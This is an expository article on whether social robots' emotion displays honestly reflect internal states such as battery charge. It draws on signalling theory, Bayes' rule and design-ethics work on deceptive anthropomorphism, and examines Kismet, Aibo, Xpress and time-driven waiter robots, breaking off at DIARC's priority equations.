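# Robot emotion displays as honest signals of internal states

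## What makes an emotion display honest

Emotion displays are robot outputs that people read as emotion, such as a drooping head, a trembling voice, a regretful face or a slowly pulsing light. Engineers have two different reasons to build them. A display can show a person what condition the robot is in, as a fuel gauge does, but without the person having to learn to read a dial. It can also make the person like the robot, look after it and keep using it.

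Two imaginary robots can make the same display for different purposes. One lowers its head and ears when its battery runs low and raises them again on the charger. The other lowers its head and ears in the same way on a full battery, because its makers noticed that people pet a robot that droops. An observer could not tell the two apart by their posture.

The battery robot's droop is a grounded display, meaning that whether and how strongly it occurs depends on an operational state. An operational state is a measurable condition that affects what the robot can do, such as its charge, motor temperature, the time left for a task, a failed grasp or low confidence in what it has just heard. The petting robot's droop is a scripted display, meaning that its makers program it to occur at preset moments or choose it for its effect on the user, regardless of the robot's state.

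An invented need is an awkward case in between. Suppose the makers of the petting robot add a software variable called "loneliness" that rises by one point for every minute without a touch and triggers the droop at forty. The droop now depends on a number inside the machine that an engineer could print out, but the number measures no physical condition of the robot, which runs as well at forty points as at zero. The variable does record the time since anyone touched the robot, so an owner who read the droop as a sign of that time would be right, but it seems unlikely that many owners would read it that way.

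According to *A Survey of Robotics and Emotion* (2020), the dominant approach in robot emotion research treats displays as revealing the robot's inner state, which leaves out the possibility that the two do not match.

### Cues, signals and the cost of faking

Biologists studied what keeps signals honest before roboticists did. Many animals could gain by exaggerating their strength, health or hunger, yet many of their signals to one another are reliable.

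The usual starting point is the difference between a cue and a signal. A cue is a trait that others can use although it did not evolve to inform them. A wolf can recognise an injured deer as easy prey by its limp, for example, but the limp does not benefit the deer. *Animal Signals* (Maynard Smith and Harper, 2003) defines a signal as an act or structure that changes the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receivers' response also evolved. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes this definition and adds that learning and social transmission can play the same role as genetic selection.

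Robots also give off cues that people can mistake for expressions of an internal state. In one study reviewed in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025), a person thought that MiRo, a small animal-like robot, might be "sick" when it was only off. In another, a resident said of the humanoid robot Pepper in sleep mode, "He is so saggy, isn't he?" Pepper's slump was part of the sleep mode and expressed nothing. In *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, Axelsson and Shevlin (2026) distinguish anthropomorphism, the humanlike qualities that users perceive, from anthropomimesis, the humanlike features that developers build in. They would hold designers responsible mainly for what they build in, but they make an exception for vulnerable users, including children and cognitively impaired people. The resident who found Pepper saggy falls under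 that exception.

A signal is honest if it reliably accompanies the state its receivers take it to show. Maynard Smith and Harper point out that most animal signals must be reliable, since receivers would otherwise ignore them. This explains why a dishonest signaling system tends to collapse, but not what stops an individual from cheating.

Physical limits keep some signals honest. A bouncer cannot flex muscle he does not have, and a small tiger cannot leave scratch marks high on a tree. Biologists call these index signals.

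Where the body does not rule out cheating, the best-known proposal is that signals stay honest because they harm the signaller. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi argued that a peacock's tail is convincing because it is a handicap that endangers the bird, and only a high-quality male can survive it. Biologists doubted the idea until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model in which honest signals evolve if making a signal bigger harms low-quality males more than high-quality males. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022) quotes Grafen's sweeping conclusion that a trait that signals quality "must be a handicap".

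Many biologists no longer accept Zahavi's claim that waste itself guarantees honesty. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen's model never supported it, because males in the model invest as much in the signal as their condition allows, and selection favours efficient investment. Later theory showed that costs to honest signallers are neither necessary nor sufficient to keep a signal honest. Honesty depends on the costs a cheat would face, or on how much less a cheat would gain.

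Grafen himself, in work with two colleagues, later put the point in a form that helps with robots. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, start from a trait that already grows with quality for ordinary reasons, before any female pays attention to it. They write a male's fitness as

w = exp(λp) × exp(−½ × ((a − n) / σ)²)

Here a is the size of the trait, p is the quality that females infer from it, and n is the size that would be best for a male of his quality if females did not judge it. The number λ sets how much the females' judgement matters, and σ sets how easily a male can depart from n. The size n rises with true quality along a line of slope β. When the slope is steep, a weak male would have to grow a trait far from his own n to look strong, which would do him great harm, so the signal stays honest with little exaggeration.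 When the slope is shallow, faking does a male less harm, so strong males have to exaggerate a great deal to stand out. The signal is honest in both cases, provided that the slope is not zero.

A robot can droop by lowering its head, which takes one small motor movement and the same energy whether its battery is full or nearly empty. A droop is therefore easy to fake. Speed is harder to fake because a robot with a nearly empty battery cannot race across the room, but any robot can move slowly. Frightened voices and sorry faces also show weakness or trouble, and they are just as easy to fake.

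The nearest animal parallel is probably a begging chick. In many species, hungrier chicks beg harder and parents give more food to the chicks that beg more, so every chick has a reason to exaggerate its hunger. If all of them did, parents would do better to ignore the begging and divide the food by some other rule. But while a chick can't choose how hungry it is, a robot's designer writes the droop, the condition that triggers it and, if the need is invented, the need as well. A software update could turn the battery robot into the petting robot overnight by adding one line of code.

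The honesty of a robot's display depends on which variables the software reads before producing it, and on whether somebody other than the maker can check. A tester can do this without the source code. They can drain the battery while keeping everything else constant and see whether the head droops, then keep the robot fully charged for a day and count the droops. Shared interests also help. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that theorists expect honest signals where sender and receiver want the same thing or meet repeatedly. Owner and maker both want the robot to reach its charger, but they may not both want the owner to spend another hour a day with it.

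Huang and Moore (2022), in *Is honesty the best policy for mismatched partners?*, apply the biological idea of honest signals to robot design. They hypothesise that a social robot's looks, voice and behaviour should match its real capabilities, so that people form sensible expectations of it. They take honest signals to be signals that nobody can fake. A robot's voice or posture can always be faked, so only their aim of matching a robot's outward signals to what is inside it applies to emotion displays.

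Definitions also differ on whether an honest display must match the facts or only the robot's information. *Communicative Robot Signals* (2023) classes a signal as honest or deceptive by the information the robot has, regardless of the facts. If a robot droops because its broken gauge reads 5 percent on a full battery, the droop is honest under this typology. It is not honest by the biologists' standard, because an owner who trusts it will be wrong. The biologists' standard is more useful to a person deciding how to respond to a drooping robot, but the typology separates a broken sensor from a designer's trick, and people will want to blame the two differently.

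### How much a droop is worth

Reliability comes in degrees, and Bayes' rule gives the degree. Suppose the battery robot's charge is low 10 percent of the time. The droop appears in 95 percent of the low-charge moments and, through sensor noise and clumsy programming, in 5 percent of the others. The probability that charge is low, given a droop, is

(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.140 ≈ 0.68

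In a thousand moments, the owner sees the robot droop 140 times, and its charge is low in 95 of those cases, or about 68 percent. The droop is a useful signal, though less certain than the 95 percent figure might suggest.

Now let the makers have the robot droop to attract attention as well, so that the head goes down in 20 percent of the moments when charge is not low. The response to a low battery is exactly as before. The probability becomes

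(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.275 ≈ 0.35

Two in three droops are now false alarms. Both versions droop in 95 percent of low-charge moments, so a tester who only drained the battery would notice no difference between them. They differ only when the battery is charged. An upright head is almost as reliable a signal as before, since charge is low in fewer than 1 percent of upright moments in either version.

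Huang and Moore, borrowing from work on animal signals, say that honest signals reduce uncertainty if they are correct "on average". But a high average can hide frequent errors in the signal that the owner acts on. The attention-seeking robot's posture matches its charge about 82 percent of the time, counting the moments when it is upright, but it is wrong most of the times that it droops, which is when the owner gets up to look.

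The wiring alone doesn't determine how reliable a display is, either. If an owner docked the original, purely battery-driven robot every night, its charge might be low only 2 percent of the time. With the same software, a droop would then mean low charge only about 28 percent of the time. The display would be as well grounded as before, but it would be a poor guide to the robot's charge because low charge would be rare.

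The mixed robot resembles a case in biology. The harmless scarlet kingsnake has stripes like those of the venomous coral snake, and predators leave it alone as long as real coral snakes are common enough to make caution worthwhile. A scripted droop benefits from grounded ones in the same way, and also from older human responses. Sætra (2020), in *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI*, argues that social robots exploit responses that evolved for purposes unrelated to machines. People respond to a sinking head because of what it means in other people and in animals, so an owner may keep responding to it long after the robot's record has stopped justifying the response.

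### Honest anthropomorphism

Roboticists and lawyers raised the same concern on ethical grounds. The *Principles of Robotics* of the EPSRC, the British research council for engineering, include a rule that robots should not be designed deceptively to exploit vulnerable users and that "their machine nature should be transparent" (wording as reproduced by the World Economic Forum, 2016).

The phrase "honest anthropomorphism" comes from *Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017), a law review article about privacy that sets out five principles for designing home robots. Four are familiar from data protection: collect little data, state the purpose, limit the use, and keep users informed and involved. The other, honest anthropomorphism, requires that a robot's humanlike features not mislead people about what the robot is doing or can do. The motivating example is a robot that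 turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording. People take a averted gaze to mean that they aren't being watched, so they relax.

*Block that metaphor* (Grossman, 2018), a column on that year's Privacy Law Scholars conference, describes a draft that Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger brought there, which classified ways of breaking the principle under the name "dishonest anthropomorphism". One privacy problem Grossman describes is thermal sensors that can see through walls, which people do not guard against because no human guest has them. The published version, *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (Leong and Selinger, 2019), credits the principle to Kaminski and colleagues. It classifies the breaches and the harms they cause using boundary management theory, which concerns how people control what others learn about them.

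The cases so far involve concealment, as when a robot turns its eyes away but can still see. The petting robot's droop has a different fault because it signals a state the robot does not have, so the principle has to stretch to cover it. It is harder to say whether a display grounded in a real internal state satisfies the principle, since a droop can accurately show the battery's state while everything else it suggests is false.

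### Danaher's three kinds of deception

The philosopher John Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, counts a robot as deceptive when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to that signal, and this serves a further end, either the robot's or a third party's, such as the manufacturer's. He distinguishes kinds of deception by what the signal is about.

- **External state deception** concerns the world outside the robot. A diagnostic robot might give a patient a false picture of their health to sell a treatment.
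- **Superficial state deception** suggests a capacity or internal state that the robot lacks. The petting robot's droop belongs here if people take it for exhaustion.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity or internal state that the robot has. The averted eyes with the running camera are the standard case. So is a robot that keeps up a cheerful face until its battery dies halfway through a job.

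Danaher regards hidden state deception as the most serious of these, and as a form of betrayal when people have come to treat the robot as a companion. He thinks superficial state deception is usually not deception at all. He bases this on a position he calls ethical behaviourism, which holds that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's feelings, because nobody has direct access to them. If a robot's behaviour is complete and consistent enough, people are therefore entitled to take the feeling as genuine. Painted eyes do not entitle people to believe that a robot can see, because nothing else the robot does fits with sight. Danaher's main opponent is Sherry Turkle, a critic of emotional machines, for whom "simulated feeling is never feeling".

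Whether or not Danaher's ethical behaviourism is right about feelings, it hardly applies to battery charge. His argument depends on there being no inner fact that anyone can check, and anyone with a voltmeter can check a battery's charge. A robot that droops on a full battery is therefore giving a false signal of low charge, however consistently it does so. Ethical behaviourism could defend the droop only as a signal of something else, such as sadness. A display can also be accurate about charge even if it is unsettled whether the robot is sad.

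Danaher adds a practical test, named after Cyrano de Bergerac, who wrote love letters for another man. The test is to ask whose motives the robot's signals really serve. The battery robot's signals mostly serve the owner's motives, and the petting robot's mostly serve the maker's.

### Three questions to ask of a display

To find out whether an emotion display tracks an internal state, researchers can examine the robot's design and code and run tests, such as draining the battery and counting how often the robot droops. A demonstration video is not evidence, because a scripted droop looks the same on film as one caused by a low battery.

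An emotion display is useful only if people can read the robot's internal state from it. Even if a robot reliably droops when its battery is low, the droop is no use to an owner who takes it for a fault in the neck joint. Only experiments with people can show whether they understand the display, and experimenters often stage the state it is meant to signal. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person controls a robot that participants take to be autonomous. Such a study can establish that people understand a droop as low charge even though no battery was low, but it can't show whether any working robot droops at the right moments.

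The honesty of a display also depends on whether it suggests a feeling. A small red light can track battery charge as well as a drooping head can, but few people would call the light unhappy. The drooping head suggests misery, which a low charge does not support, and it would do so even if every droop were accurate and every owner understood it. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) likens a low battery to hunger, then asks what would distinguish a robot that has a low battery from one that feels bad about having it.

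## Kismet and Aibo: expressions driven by invented needs

Real robots have used versions of the imaginary petting robot's loneliness counter, some of them far more elaborate. The best documented example is Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1990s. Kismet was about one and a half times the size of an adult's head and could move in 21 independent ways. Three of these directed its gaze, three moved its head, and fifteen moved its eyelids, eyebrows, lips and ears. It had four cameras and several microphones, and it answered people in babble.

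Breazeal (1998) modeled Kismet's interactions with people on those between an infant and its caretaker. She hoped that people would eventually teach such a robot the way they teach a baby. A baby's emotional responses help the caretaker work out what the baby needs, and whether a game has become too dull or too exciting. Kismet was meant to guide people in the same way, but a robot head doesn't get hungry or cold, so Breazeal wrote needs into its software.

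### Three drives

Breazeal (2003), in *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots*, describes three of these needs, which she calls drives. The social drive is for the company of people, the stimulation drive is for things such as colourful toys, and the fatigue drive is for rest. Each drive is a number that ranges from a large negative value to a large positive one, with a comfortable band in the middle.

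When nobody is in front of the robot, the social drive's number rises on its own until it passes the top of its band. Breazeal calls this the under-stimulated regime and describes the robot as "lonely", in quotation marks. Someone who plays gently with the robot brings the number back into the band. Someone who moves about too much, or comes too close to the robot's eyes, pushes it below the band, into the overwhelmed regime. The stimulation drive works the same way with toys.

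Kismet's fatigue drive rises for as long as the robot is awake. Despite its name, it does not measure motor heat or a fading power supply. Past a threshold, the robot goes to sleep, and during sleep all three drives return to their comfortable bands.

Each drive also favours the behaviours that would satisfy it, so a high social number makes Kismet look for faces. While the social drive is dominant, Kismet treats a bright toy as unwanted, even if the person holds it at a good distance and moves it at a good speed.

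### From events to an emotion

Kismet's software registers events with small detectors that Breazeal designed by hand and calls releasers. The releaser for a threatening toy switches on when a toy is too close and moving too fast. Other releasers monitor the robot itself. Each regime of each drive has one, and others detect success or delay in reaching the robot's current goal.

An active releaser contributes three numbers, each between −1250 and +1250: arousal (how stimulating the event is), valence (how pleasant it is) and stance (whether the robot should approach or withdraw). A threatening toy, for example, has an arousal of 1200, a valence of −1000 and a stance of −1000. A drive in its comfortable band contributes positive valence and medium arousal. An under-stimulated drive contributes negative valence and low arousal, which makes the robot look bored and eventually sorrowful. An overwhelmed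 drive contributes negative valence and high arousal, which makes the robot look distressed. Praise, which the software recognises from tone of voice, raises valence, while scolding contributes negative valence and low arousal.

Breazeal chose these values. A designer who wanted a solitary robot could have given the under-stimulated social drive a positive valence, and Kismet would have looked content in an empty room.

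The software must then select one emotion. Kismet has nine emotion processes: joy, anger, disgust, fear, sorrow, surprise, interest, boredom and calm. Each has its own region in the space defined by arousal, valence and stance. Fear, for example, lies where arousal is high, valence is negative and stance is withdrawn. Each process averages the contributions that could belong to its region and scores how deep inside the region the average falls.

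Breazeal adopted this scheme after a simpler one failed. The earlier version averaged all the contributions, so a tired Kismet showed no fear of a threatening toy. The low arousal from fatigue cancelled the high arousal from the toy, leaving the robot in a neutral, slightly unpleasant state when it should have protected itself.

The score then enters a short sum:

A = E + B + P − δ

A is the activation of the emotion, and E is the score from the previous step. B is a constant that makes some emotions easier to trigger. P is a bonus for the emotion already active, which stops the robot from flickering between two emotions. The decay term δ returns an active emotion to its resting level within seconds. The robot selects the process with the highest activation and sends its position in the space to the motors.

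### From an emotion to a face

Kismet does not store one finished face for each emotion. Breazeal designed nine basic facial postures, and the software mixes them. Six lie at the ends of the three axes: surprise at high arousal, fatigue at low arousal, contentment at positive valence, unhappiness at negative valence, an accepting look at open stance and a stern look at closed stance. The remaining three are special postures for anger, fear and disgust, which have features the others cannot produce, such as the snarl of an angry mouth. The mixture is

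face = C(arousal) + C(valence) + C(stance)

C(arousal) = α × surprise + (1 − α) × fatigue

C(valence) = β × content + (1 − β) × unhappy

C(stance) = F + (1 − d) × (γ × accepting + (1 − γ) × stern)

The weights α, β and γ run from 0 to 1 and depend on where the robot is on each axis. F is the contribution of the special postures, and d is their total weight. Each special posture has an effect only near its own point in the space, and the effect decreases linearly with distance.

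In the example of the threatening toy, if α, β and γ also rise linearly along their axes, an arousal of 1200 gives α = 2450/2500 = 0.98, so the arousal term is almost pure surprise. A valence of −1000 gives β = 250/2500 = 0.1, so the valence term is 90 percent unhappy and 10 percent content. The stance weight γ is also 0.1. If the position is close enough to the fear posture to give it a weight of 0.7, the stance term is 70 percent fear, 27 percent stern and 3 percent accepting. Moving the toy back a little changes all of these weights slightly, and the face softens gradually.

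High arousal also straightens Kismet's neck, and low arousal makes it slouch. An open stance leans the neck forward, and a closed stance pulls it back. The slouch resembles the battery robot's droop, but it reflects an arousal value that falls when Kismet has had nothing to look at for a while.

### How people read Kismet

Breazeal tested Kismet's expressions on their own before she tested them in conversation. Seventeen people, including twelve children aged about 12, chose the best of ten labels for each colour photograph of the robot. Another seven people, six of them 12-year-olds, watched videos of the robot moving its face and neck and chose from seven labels. The table gives the percentage who chose the label Breazeal intended.

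| Expression | Photographs (17 people) | Videos (7 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorrow | 83 | 86 |
| Joy | 82 | 57 |
| Surprise | 82 | 71 |
| Anger | 77 | 86 |
| Disgust | 71 | 86 |
| Stern | 54 | not shown |
| Fear | 47 | 86 |
| Interest | not shown | 71 |
| Average | 71 | 78 |

Guessing would have scored 10 percent on the photographs and 14 percent on the videos, so people clearly recognised something. Fear was the hardest expression to recognise in the photographs, where people confused it with joy and surprise. Breazeal suspects this was because the ends of the robot's lips curled up slightly where they met the motors.

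She takes the higher average for the videos as a sign that movement helps, but the comparison is weak. In the video test, 86 percent means six people out of seven, so one child's answer could change a score by 14 points. The video viewers also had fewer wrong labels to choose from.

Someone who correctly labels Kismet's expression as "sorrow" has identified the emotion process behind it, but not what led to it. Kismet looks sorrowful after a long time without a person, after a long time without a toy, and after a scolding. Its face doesn't show which of these happened, so a person has to try a greeting or a toy and see whether the expression changes. Breazeal expected people to do this, but neither questionnaire asked participants what the robot lacked.

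People used Kismet's face as feedback when they talked to it. Breazeal asked five women aged 23 to 54, one of whom already knew Kismet well, to praise it, scold it, soothe it and get its attention, and to signal when they thought they had communicated their intent. They spoke English, Russian, French, German or Indonesian. All five judged their success by its face and posture. They repeated themselves with variations until the expression changed, and often exaggerated their tone when the wrong expression appeared. One woman scolded Kismet until it dipped its head, then continued in a lower and lower voice until it frowned.

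This is probably the best evidence that any of Kismet's displays was an honest signal. The women took the face to show whether the robot had registered their tone, and the face did depend on how the speech software had classified that tone. The software's latest classification is an operational state because it determines how the robot can respond. The evidence is limited, since there were only five women and the instructions gave them a reason to watch for a reaction.

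Several of the women reacted as if they had hurt Kismet. After a successful scolding they looked at the experimenter in anguish and said that they felt "terrible" or "guilty", and some apologised to the robot throughout. Kismet's sad face was an accurate sign that the scolding had registered, but the women were upset by the apparent hurt, which came from a negative valence that Breazeal had attached to scolding in the software.

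### Aibo's hunger and thirst

Sony's robot dog Aibo used the same approach in people's homes. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked with Sony engineers on a model of its behaviour based on studies of real dogs. *An Ethological and Emotional Basis for Human-Robot Interaction* (Fujita, Hasegawa and Takagi, 2002) presents such models as a foundation for entertainment robots, with examples from Aibo and a humanoid called SDR.

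Arkin's *Moving Up the Food Chain* summarises Aibo's emotional model. Like Kismet's, it has three dimensions, but with confidence in place of stance. The software locates six basic emotions within these dimensions: happiness, anger, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust. Pleasantness is high while internal variables such as hunger and thirst stay within set limits. Arousal follows a daily rhythm and rises with unexpected events. Confidence is how certainly the robot has recognised what is around it.

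Only confidence is clearly an operational state. The daily rhythm is a clock that the designers added. Hunger and thirst had little to do with the battery in an early trial of the model, in which the team ran part of the software on an Aibo in a walled pen 120 centimetres square. The six internal variables were nourishment, moisture, bladder, tiredness, curiosity and affection. A red circle 12 centimetres across stood for food, a blue one for water and a green one for the dog's master. Each variable fell as time passed and recovered while Aibo performed the matching behaviour.

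None of the six variables measured the battery's charge. Eating from a red circle restored nourishment but used a little electricity, so Aibo could be hungry on a full battery, or well fed and about to shut down. The variables did control the dog's choices, because the software combined each need with what the camera could see. A hungry Aibo with no red circle in view went exploring instead. When Aibo was hungry and could see only water, the software chose the branch for eating and drinking but found no action there that suited both the need and the object.

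Sony's engineers also developed a related design that combined real and invented needs. An imaginary stomach emptied into an imaginary bladder, mainly to make the robot more entertaining. Separate variables tracked the remaining battery charge and the robot's fatigue, which could be measured, for example, by the current its joints drew. The real and invented needs all drove behaviour through the same mechanism. A robot that could not dock itself would signal for a person to charge it, but an owner could not tell from the mechanism's output alone which requests reflected real needs.

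Arkin writes that a principal goal of entertainment robotics is to provide "the illusion of life", and that people are more likely to accept robots that can express themselves emotionally. He also describes an extension by Fujita in which the robot learns an object's name together with the change the object made to the robot's internal variables. Arkin says the robot then knows, in a sense, what the name means. For a red circle, the meaning would include a change in an appetite the designers invented.

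### What an invented need can honestly show

Kismet and this Aibo fall between the battery robot and the petting robot of the previous section. Kismet's sadness depends on a history of neglect or scolding, grows as the number behind it moves, and fades when the cause goes away. The two robots' displays are therefore not scripted in the ordinary sense, and no line of code makes Kismet look sad at a fixed moment to win sympathy. A person who plays with Kismet and sees it brighten has learned something about how the robot works.

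Kismet's face can also show what the robot will do next. Each of its emotions has one threshold for facial expression and another for action, and Breazeal set the one for expression lower. If someone shakes a toy near its eyes, Kismet first looks frightened, which gives the person a moment to stop. If the shaking continues, it closes its eyes and turns away. The frightened look is an honest signal that Kismet may soon withdraw, whether or not "frightened" is the right word for its internal state.

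Kismet's expressions are less honest about whether it needs company. Its looks of boredom and sorrow suggest that it is worse off alone, and Breazeal intended the sorrowful face to prompt people to pay attention to it. But Kismet could spend an hour alone without losing anything it needed to run.

Kismet's loneliness may be a regulator like animal hunger, which evolution happened to set, but it cannot be too high or too low because it tracks no actual shortage. Hunger can be wrong about an animal's need for energy, and an animal whose appetite fails while its energy runs out will starve. A battery gauge can likewise be wrong about the remaining charge.

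Another of Arkin's robots, a six-legged machine modelled on the praying mantis, shows how freely a designer can set a robot's needs. Its hunger and sex drive both rose with time, hunger twice as fast, and Arkin calls this arrangement arbitrary. Hunger fell to zero when an orange object reached the bottom of the camera image. An arbitrary rate does no harm in a laboratory, but a company that sells robot pets has a reason to choose a rate that keeps owners attentive. It could double the speed at which loneliness builds up, so that owners had to comfort the robot twice as often, and the display would still reflect the loneliness variable just as accurately.

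An invented need can become a real one if meeting it helps the robot learn. Breazeal tuned Kismet's drives so that its "well-being" coincided with conditions in which it could learn a great deal from people. If Kismet had learned from them, being alone would have deprived it of lessons, and its loneliness would have roughly indicated how much it was missing. But in 2003, getting Kismet to learn from these exchanges was still one of Breazeal's next steps.

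A later experiment with an Aibo came closer. In *Eliciting Caregiving Behavior in Dyadic Human-Robot Attachment-Like Interactions*, the robot explored a children's play mat, and its arousal variable rose when it met too many new perceptions at once. High arousal made it call for its caregiver, who could comfort it or leave it to cope. Once arousal fell, the robot went on exploring. The caregiver's choices strongly influenced what the robot learned. The call therefore depended on a condition that mattered to the robot's task, and answering it did more than lower the arousal variable.

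### Robot pets and their manuals

The maker's manual is often an owner's best source on how a commercial robot pet works inside. *A psychological peek into your robot*, a chapter of an older Aibo manual from Sony, lists what triggers each of the dog's emotions. Some triggers are conditions of the machine, and others are events or unmet wishes.

| Emotion | Triggers in the robot's own condition | Other triggers |
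|---|---|---|
| Joy | none listed | a favourite activity, approval, a favourite colour, a ball |
| Sadness | low battery with nobody to help | nobody to play with |
| Anger | left on the charging station when ready to resume activity | neglect, scolding |
| Surprise | none listed | loud sounds, someone suddenly getting its attention |
| Fear | unable to get up after a fall | a large gap in the floor |
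| Discontent | none listed | a disliked colour, growing anger at someone |

Aibo's fear after a fall is a grounded display if the software follows the manual, because the robot is stuck, it detects this, and its owner should pick it up. Its sadness display mixes a real need with an invented one, so it has the same problem of false alarms as the battery robot that also drooped to attract attention.

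The designers reduced this problem by giving low charge its own display. In the same manual, Sony describes four instincts, for love, search, movement and recharging, and says the robot automatically adopts a "charging posture" when the battery runs low. An owner who knows the posture can read it like a warning light. Only the recharge instinct measures a supply the robot will run out of. The love instinct grows when Aibo has been alone for a long time, and the search instinct grows when it has seen no favourite colours or movement.

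The same emotion could also have different causes on different models. For the ERS-111, an early Aibo, Sony listed the causes of sadness as the lack of a playmate, a ball or something else it liked, but did not include the battery. For the later ERS-7, Sony's *Emotions and instincts of the AIBO Entertainment Robot* adds a sleep instinct and compares the recharge instinct to the human instinct to eat. The comparison is fair in that both respond to a falling supply of energy.

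Sony discloses less about the Aibo it sells in 2026. The online guide page *aibo's desires and emotions* describes desires for affection, curiosity, sleep and showing feelings. According to the page, the robot's mood changes with its treatment and surroundings, and it may whimper when left alone. The page does not specify which variables produce the moods, how quickly they change, or whether any of them depends on the battery level.

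When an Aibo looks dull, Sony advises owners to put it into sleep mode or charge it. The dullness could mean low charge, in which case sleep mode would only slow the drain and the dog would still need its charger. It could also mean an invented desire for sleep, which sleep mode might satisfy even on a full battery. The advice covers both cases, so owners can follow it without learning which one the display meant.

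A Sony phone app also shows Aibo's mood through its background colour. The colour may help owners who find the tail and eyes hard to read. Because the colour and the tail show the same mood, owners cannot use the colour to check independently whether that mood corresponds to anything else.

Anki's Cozmo, an earlier toy robot, had needs for feeding, repair and play, but these names also don't show whether the needs were real or invented. "Feeding" would be a real need if it followed the battery and an invented one if it followed a counter in a game. A call for "repair" could come from a faulty motor or from a timer. Owners could find out by watching which needs the toy signals on a full battery. Owners of Casio's Moflin, a small furry robot pet, could do the same.

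### Xpress: faces chosen for the context

In Kismet, an engineer can trace a frown back to a releaser, its three numbers and the drive behind them. Xpress, a system from Johns Hopkins University, has no drives and uses a large language model, GPT-4, to choose and animate a robot's expressions from the words of a story or conversation. Antony, Stiber and Huang (2025) built it to avoid the small, repetitive sets of faces that designers make by hand.

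For storytelling, the software first converts the text to speech and records when each word occurs. The language model divides the story wherever the action or emotional tone shifts, and picks colours to suit each part. In response to a second prompt, it describes a suitable face for each part, based on the story so far and the faces it has already described. In response to a third, it turns each description into code that animates a drawn face with 28 adjustable features. The process takes about seven minutes for a 500-word story, so the researchers prepared the faces in advance and played them in time with the voice.

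Over twelve stories the system produced 245 different faces, and all of the code ran without errors. Fifteen adults each heard three stories and estimated, on average, that the face suited the story about 72 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of nearly 22 points. They rated the match between face and story at 3.48 on a five-point scale, a little above neutral. One participant remembered a scene in which the robot should have been a bit scared but "didn't look *that* scared", and two could not connect the changing shapes and colours with emotions at all.

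This tests whether the face fits the story, which is the right test for a storyteller. If a robot looks frightened during a horror story, few listeners would think that it was in danger, just as few would think that an actor was. Antony and colleagues also used the method in a version for conversation. When a robot looks concerned at what a person has just told it, the person has much more reason to take the face as the robot's own reaction. But the system chooses that face from the speech, the setting and the history of the exchange. A failing motor or an almost empty battery would not change it unless someone put that information into the prompt.

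Developers could easily add the robot's condition to Xpress's prompt, and the face might then track it. But a language model would still judge what suits the moment, and nobody would have specified how much a low battery should count against a cheerful topic. Breazeal could look up the valence she had given to scolding, but Xpress's developers could learn the effect of a low battery only by testing the robot at different levels of charge.

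## A robot whose voice sounds frightened as time runs out

Kismet's loneliness didn't measure a real shortage, but a robot with a job can run short of time, and the people working with it need to know when it does. Roboticists began tying robots' emotions to time around 2000, with a pair of robot waiters.

### Butler and the late refill

Murphy, Lisetti and colleagues (2002), in *Emotion-based control of cooperating heterogeneous mobile robots*, wanted to prevent deadlock, in which one robot in a team keeps waiting for another that has broken down or been delayed. Their two robot waiters, named as Butler and Leguin in Marpaung and Lisetti's *Multilevel Emotion Modeling for Autonomous Agents* (2004), served hors d'oeuvres at an artificial intelligence conference in 2000. Butler carried a tray through the crowd and used a laser sensor to detect when a guest took something from it. Leguin waited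 at the refill station until Butler called for a full tray.

In *The Utility of Affect Expression in Natural Language Interactions* (2006), Scheutz, Schermerhorn and Kramer, who later built a related system, describe how the waiters' emotions worked. The software estimated how long the food would last (time-to-empty) and how long the next tray would take (time-to-refill). When these estimates crossed fixed limits, the software moved the robot from one emotional state to another, and each state had its own tendency to act.

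Suppose Butler's tray will be empty in four minutes. If Leguin is two minutes away with a new one, Butler can keep serving. If the crowd has blocked Leguin and the new tray is eight minutes away, the tray will be empty for four minutes unless Butler acts. An emotional state could change the intensity of what a robot was already doing, or replace that behaviour, so that Butler stopped serving and set off to intercept Leguin. According to *Social Robots*, a page from Lisetti's laboratory at Florida International University, Butler expressed more and more frustration as the delay grew, until it fetched the tray itself.

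Butler's frustration was a grounded display, since it depended on how much food was left and how late the refill was. A guest who took it as a sign that Butler was about to leave would often have been right. But Leguin, which most needed to know about the problem, got its messages over a wireless network and didn't need Butler to act frustrated.

Lisetti's next robot, Cherry, showed frustration to people. Cherry was a small office guide and messenger with a woman's animated face on a laptop. In *A Social Informatics Approach to Human–Robot Interaction With a Service Social Robot*, Lisetti, Brown and colleagues (2004) tied its negative expressions to how long a task had been stuck. Cherry looked frustrated when it found an office door closed, sad if the door stayed closed for a while, and angry after a long wait. It also said, "I can't do this, because of this I feel bad." It was true that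 Cherry couldn't do the task, but the words about feeling bad came from a linguist's general definition of frustration, which the software repeated whenever a door was shut.

In a survey of 25 students and staff who had seen Cherry demonstrated, most liked the idea of robots with emotions but were neutral about robots that display frustration. On average, they wanted a robot in difficulty to look frustrated and also list the commands it could not carry out. This makes sense because a frustrated face attracts attention but doesn't show which command failed.

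Marpaung and Lisetti gave the same duties to a sturdier robot, Petra, whose software kept a score for each of five emotions. Closed doors raised the sadness score, and repeated closed doors raised the anger score. If happiness tied with other emotions for the highest score, the software chose happiness. Petra could therefore show a person only a happy face when its anger score was just as high.

### Urgency, importance and priority

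The software that Scheutz and colleagues built is called DIARC, which stands for "distributed integrated affect, reflection, and cognition". It keeps a list of goals and works on the one with the highest priority. Butler's software went directly from the time estimates to an emotion and an action, whereas DIARC also calculates how much a goal is worth:

U = (TA − TR) / TA

I = (B × AP) − (C × AN)

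P = U × I

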